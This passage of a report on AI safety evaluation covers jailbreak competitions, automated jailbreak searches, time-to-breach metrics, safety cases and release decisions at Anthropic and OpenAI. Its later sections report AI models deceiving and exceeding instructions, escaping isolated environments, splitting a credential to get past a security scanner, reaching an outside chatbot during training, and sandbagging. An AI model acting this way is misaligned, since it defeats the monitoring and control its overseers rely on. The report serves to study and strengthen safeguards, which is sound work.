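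| Public competition | Prizes and staff to run it | Many people's ideas, but only on models and topics that are safe to give to strangers | Moderate, since organisers can replay the recorded attacks |
| Automated attacks | From under $100 to large computing budgets | Huge numbers of variations, often on known types of attack | High, if testers keep the software and settings |

The best-known competition took place in spring 2025, when Gray Swan and AISI invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants tried to make the agents break their rules in realistic settings. In one example, an assistant disclosed another patient's medical records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

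That is about one success in every 30 attempts, which may sound reassuring, but an attacker with a free afternoon can easily make 100.

Anthropic held a public challenge in February 2025 to test its filters against questions about chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had earlier run a private bounty programme in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the public challenge was the better test of a product that people could use.

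Attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, which is making competitions harder to run. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The platform's community grew to about 15,000 people. Chief executive Matt Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models, and that the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000, and the company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. It tests models without safeguards only in private, with vetted participants.

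Automated attacks don't depend on recruiting anyone. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000. OpenAI's figure of 200,000 hours for part of the work on Astra isn't comparable, because it leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so such searches can do more than repeat old attacks.

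If developers test a model with the same attacking software they trained it against, the model may have learned to resist only that attacker. OpenAI addressed this risk for Astra by taking half of its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker that it hadn't used in training.

The results of jailbreak testing depend heavily on the choice of attacker. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using its software would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost at more than $14,000. Yet AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. AISI had skilled people and inside information, and it attacked versions that OpenAI was still fixing, while FAR.AI was simulating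 an attacker who makes little effort. A developer's safeguards would look much stronger if it reported only the automated result than if it reported only AISI's.

### How long a breach takes

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so checking whether one exists is a poor way to compare models. AISI records how much expert time it takes to find one. The figures below come from AISI and from its red-team leader, Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*.

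| Comparison | Quicker to breach | Slower to breach |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Latest models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests compared with biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

A test that recorded only whether AISI succeeded would miss the 40-fold difference in the top row. The bottom row shows why one figure should not be quoted for a whole model, as developers have put most of their effort into biology. In the spring of 2026, AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is much longer than ten minutes, though the models and requests were different.

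Safeguards have improved more through investment than through models becoming more capable. When AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition, the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be harder to breach just because it is more capable. Open-weight models, whose safeguards an attacker can remove, are still quick to breach.

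Testers can also compare the time and money needed to breach a safeguard with what the attacker in a threat model has. The hospital ransomware gang has up to a week and at least $50,000. A safeguard that holds for ten minutes won't stop it, and one that costs $14,000 to break may not either. A safeguard that took AISI's experts seven hours to break might stop the gang, but only if nobody sells or publishes the method.

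The speed of repairs matters just as much. Suppose an attacker works without a break, needs *s* hours to find a jailbreak, and can use it for *u* hours before the developer blocks it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

*u* / (*s* + *u*)

If repairs take a week (168 hours), raising the search time from ten minutes to seven hours lowers this share only from 99.9% to 96%. If repairs take seven hours, the same change lowers it from 98% to 50%. Developers who make jailbreaks harder to find but take a week to notice them will therefore gain little. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have looked at whether the software industry's methods for reporting flaws could help with AI safeguards. Bounties also give outsiders a reason to report what they find.

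Davies himself calls time to breach "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill, their access and what they already know. In Anthropic's public challenge, one universal jailbreak took about 3,700 hours of mostly amateur effort, which can't sensibly be compared with seven hours of work by AISI. Luck also affects the result. If finding a jailbreak is like waiting for a random event, a single search that takes seven hours is consistent with a true average of about two to 280 hours. Several teams working separately would give a better estimate, but skilled teams are scarce.

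The measurement also goes out of date. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. A model that took seven hours to breach last year might take one hour now, so testers need to keep measuring old models as well as new ones.

### Red-teaming in ordinary products

Most companies that use AI build a product around another company's model. Their red-teamers test whether a customer can see someone else's account, or whether a hidden instruction on a website can make an assistant send private files to a stranger.

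Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) did much to explain red-teaming to a wider audience. The company's red team starts with what the system can do and where people will use it, then attacks the whole product as a real adversary would. The weakness may have little to do with the model; in one case it was an outdated video-processing component, which ordinary security testing could also have caught. The team uses automation to try more attacks but relies on people to judge harms that depend on context, such as a chatbot responding badly to someone in distress.

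OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a guide to red-teaming generative AI in January 2025. It covers the model, the application around it, the underlying systems, and what happens when people and other software use the product. A company with no AI researchers can follow much of the guide because it builds on security work that many companies already do.

Outside help is still useful for products sold around the world. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance through which Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Local testers may notice problems that a team in Seattle would miss. The international network's exercise had already found somewhat weaker safeguards in languages other than English.

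This work has a different aim from testing for catastrophic misuse. A company that buys a model can limit its permissions or add a filter but usually can't retrain it, so its red-teamers concentrate on what the product can access. Such tests, including those in Singapore's pilot, don't show whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, and attacking a model's biological safeguards for months won't show whether a hospital has connected it safely to patients' records.

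### When the word means too little

Red-teaming a model can mean an afternoon of prompting by non-specialists or months of work by specialists. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found that its meaning and its role in regulation remained unclear. They consider "red-teaming" a valuable umbrella term but argue that presenting the practice as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little.

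The criticism fairly describes how companies use the word "red-teaming", but it applies much less to work like AISI's, which has exposed specific weaknesses that developers then fixed. Readers often can't tell which kind of work a company did.

Feffer and Sinha's paper offers a bank of questions to guide future exercises. AISI then published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025, and in May an example of how to use the results in a structured argument that a model is safe. All three can help testers plan and report their work, but companies can ignore them.

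FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that every leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least one developer already defends against in a working product, so a company that falls short can't say that the technology doesn't exist. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

FAR.AI stresses that passing doesn't show that a model is secure. Developers might also defend against only the listed attacks, much as they can train on a public benchmark. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret and plans to update the standard as attackers find new ones.

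Even without a common standard, companies could help readers judge their claims and tell an afternoon of prompting from months of testing. They could publish who attacked the model, for how many hours and with what access; what counted as a breach; how many breaches the testers found; and whether the same people attacked again after the fixes.

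## From test results to a release decision

A developer that has finished testing has benchmark scores, a list of the ways red-teamers got past the safeguards, and perhaps an uplift study. To decide on a release, it needs an argument that connects these results to the harm in the threat model. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use a safety case for this, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says the argument should cover a system from development through the period after release.

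For misuse, a developer can argue that the model is unable to give dangerous help, or that safeguards will stop people from getting that help. For harm the model might cause by itself, the developer may also have to argue that the model will behave well even when it could cause harm.

### The argument from inability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument from inability for cyberattacks. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks this into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result to support, for example that the model did no better than a cybersecurity apprentice at finding software flaws. It also records the assumptions behind each step and the "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

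In the hospital ransomware example, a developer might argue that the model failed to get through a simulated hospital network, so releasing it won't lead to more attacks on hospitals. That follows only if four premises are true:

1. The threat model covers the routes to harm that matter.
2. The test covers the steps that decide whether an attack succeeds.
3. Elicitation came close to the best the model can do.
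4. Later tools or training won't add much.

Goemans and colleagues check that they have covered the routes that matter by starting with the easiest ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but models' abilities are uneven. On FrontierCyber, both of the OpenAI models that Irregular compared did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The template relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case and respond. A developer that has published a model's weights can still watch for attacks and revise the safety case, but it can't withdraw the model.

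The test uses a stand-in for the real task. For an argument from inability, the best stand-in is a step that the attacker can't skip, in a version no harder than the real one. A model that can't spread through an undefended practice network probably can't spread through a defended hospital network either. Failing a hacking puzzle is much weaker evidence, because the attacker may never face one. A model that fails alone might still help a person, so Goemans and colleagues also compare attackers. In their template, a non-expert with the model shouldn't do the task as well as an apprentice.

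Elicitation is harder to check, because nobody knows what a model's best is. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can bring out everything that internet users will after release, and that developers should set their thresholds with this in mind. Test results give some idea of how much margin to leave. Suppose a model first scores 30%, a week's work on prompts and tools raises this to 45%, and a second week raises it to 46%. The testers are probably near the limit of those methods, and a danger threshold of 60% leaves a reasonable margin. If the second week had raised the score to 58%, they would not know where the limit was. Even a score that has levelled off could rise again with fine-tuning. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so a low score or good behaviour is weaker evidence of what they will do after release.

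Later tools may let people get more out of a model even if its weights stay the same. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, mentions that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A test of one agent is poor evidence of what a group that size could do. The developer of a closed model can set an expiry date for the conclusion it draws from testing, then test again.

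Small doubts about each premise add up. A developer that is 90% confident of each one, assuming the others hold, can be only about 66% confident of all four (0.9^4). If one of them is false, the model might still be harmless, but the tests would no longer be good evidence that it is.

### Why a positive result counts for more

A model that completes a task without cheating can do it, but one that fails may still have the ability. The failure may be due to a bad prompt, a missing tool, too little time or deliberate underperformance.

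Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and suppose a model without it would pass their test 2% of the time, through cheating or a marking error. The table shows how likely they should think the capability is after one run, depending on how well their elicitation works.

| How often a model with the capability passes | Chance that the model has it, after a pass | After a failure |
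|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 23% |
| 40% | 95% | 38% |

Poor elicitation barely changes the meaning of a pass, but it makes a failure much less reassuring. Repeating the test helps if the model failed by chance, but not if it lacked a tool it needed, because it will fail for the same reason every time.

A model's high score on a test is strong evidence only about the task tested, as the gap between models' virology scores and the laboratory trial showed. A developer can still sensibly add safeguards in response to a high score without believing that the model would enable an attack.

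### The argument from safeguards

When a developer can't argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to show that the attackers in its threat model won't be able to use that ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. The attacker in this example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

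Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has got answered after a given time. The developer grades the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). It uses these results to estimate how long the safeguards delay an attacker, then combines this delay with estimates of how long attackers are willing to spend and how their chance of success grows with time.

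In an invented example, 100 novices start an attempt each year. Half give up after one month and the other half after six. Without the model, nobody succeeds within a month, and 1% of those who continue for six months succeed. With an unprotected model, 1% succeed in one month, 3% in four months and 5% in six.

| Case | Successes among those who stop after one month | Successes among those who stop after six | Added by the model |
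|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Safeguards that take two months to get past | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Safeguards that take five months to get past | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In this example, safeguards that take two months to bypass prevent 60% of the added harm, and those that take five months prevent all of it. But in AISI's published comparisons, its experts needed only hours. If a novice also needed only seven hours, the safeguards would prevent almost none of the added harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much slower novices are than experts, and on whether the developer catches novices before they succeed.

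Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be more capable than the average novice, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution. The requests have to be representative, the safeguards in the test can't be stronger than those in the product, and the model has to behave the same way in both. The developer tests account bans separately, because banning the red-teamers would keep interrupting their search for jailbreaks. It tells the red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it, which a second team estimates by trying to get past the identity checks.

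This argument also needs more upkeep than the argument from inability. In Clymer and colleagues' invented example, the developer keeps attacking its own safeguards after release, pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It has to act before the estimated risk passes its limit. If it needs a month to react, it must also show that the risk would stay acceptable for that month if the safeguards suddenly failed. In the example, a month without them would add about 0.2 successes. The developer also needs good evidence about its security, because a thief with a copy of the weights would face none of these safeguards.

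Clymer and colleagues' template requires a number for acceptable risk, while Goemans and colleagues put the limit in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Experts' risk estimates differ widely, so the most useful part of the calculation is probably how long safeguards delay someone trying to misuse the model, which a developer can measure and try to increase.

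### Decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on its own scale of safeguards. These included filters aimed at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give novices serious help with weapons, though it had not established that it could. Clymer and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic statement that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards.

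Anthropic therefore stopped relying on the model's lack of the capability once that was in doubt, without waiting for proof that the model had it. This is reasonable when one of the two possible mistakes would be much worse than the other. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as having unnecessary safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it completely, they are worth having once the chance that the model has the capability exceeds 1%. If they would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold is 2%.

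OpenAI couldn't rely on safeguards when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, so it tested how capable an attacker might make the larger model. It trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges, trying to make each as capable as possible. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might slightly improve on the biological abilities of existing open models, but didn't do so substantially.

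This was a much better test of elicitation and later training than prompting alone. But the result was only as reassuring as OpenAI's judgement of o3, a model that had outscored 94% of the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. An attacker may also have better training methods in a few years, so, as Goemans and colleagues point out, a safety case for an open model needs more foresight.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed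 apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. That makes these faults more serious, because a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. That decision is consistent with cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because access limits and request filters can keep a dangerous ability from most attackers but do much less to protect honest customers from a model that deceives them. The cancellation kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, but OpenAI still had to prevent it from doing harm inside the company.

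On the day it confirmed that decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

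OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. The company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. 日本時事新聞 summarises the stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
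| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

Each stage needs a different safety argument. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so a safety case for that stage would have to show that the model can't escape and that staff would notice if it did. Once staff use the model, the safety case can't rely on isolation, because the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

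### Does testing at release come too late?

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers had focused too much on the moment of release. Testing just before sale makes sense for products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but an AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might pursue unintended goals, perhaps even during training. Testing at release can do very little about these risks.

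METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from public use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, to test it before widespread internal use at the latest, and to improve their security and monitoring. It also asked for more openness about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

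The incidents of 2026 support this. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test at release would never have covered it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another internal model, built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when their isolated environment blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out so that it could post its results on a public website. In another case, it split an access credential into two disguised pieces to get past a security scanner.

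OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed this behaviour, so testing earlier isn't enough if the tests are too short. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

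Testing earlier can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test with reduced safeguards. Tests also can't cover everything that happens during training. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run.

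According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. A model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before staff can use it outside isolation. Some of these tests replay records of earlier programming sessions. OpenAI has thus adopted part of what METR recommended.

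There is still a strong case for testing at release. METR called such testing probably necessary and objected only to treating it as sufficient. Release gives many more people access to the model, some of whom will try to make it do harm. The safeguards may not be finished until shortly before release, and further training can make earlier test results out of date. Developers also can't withdraw open weights once they have released them.

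Before staff rely on a model, developers should test whether it stays within its limits, and they should repeat those tests after major training. Jailbreak tests have to wait until the safeguards that customers will face are in place. At release, testers can also use evidence from inside the company. OpenAI, for example, reviews alerts from internal use and looks for changes in the model's behaviour.

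Outsiders need much deeper access to do the earlier tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site on its premises. The pilot has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and conversations with employees. It is a step towards the earlier outside testing that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had asked for.

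### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a release decision only if they can check the premises behind it. In August 2025, researchers published STREAM, a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks in their model reports. Under the standard, developers should explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people did on the same tasks, and how the results affected their conclusions.

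Canadian guidance covers evaluations more generally. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, belongs to a series by members of the international testing network. It asks evaluators to disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Applied to the argument from inability, the two sets of advice suggest a list like this:

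| Premise | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| The threat model covers the routes that matter | The attacker and harm the testers had in mind, and any routes they did not examine |
| The test covers the decisive steps | What the tasks involved, how the testers scored them, and how people with relevant skills did |
| Elicitation came near the model's best | The version, prompts, tools, computing budget, attempts and refusals, and whether more effort was still raising the score |
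| Later tools or training won't add much | The date of the test, the margin below the threshold, and what would lead the developer to test again |

ISED wants a confidence interval with almost every result, such as 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. A report that compares models should also give the interval for the difference, because two models' intervals can overlap even when the models really differ. If a second model answered 87 correctly on a separate set of 100 similar questions, it could be from about six points worse than the first to 14 points better.

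Some details, such as hazardous test questions and working jailbreaks, have to stay secret. ISED suggests deciding separately what the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer should see. Testers can still tell the public how they built and checked a secret set of questions, perhaps with invented examples. The developer needs the full details of a jailbreak to fix it.

Readers can't tell whether a test could have changed the release decision unless the developer publishes the score that would have led it to delay the release or add safeguards. A developer can usually publish that score without helping an attacker.
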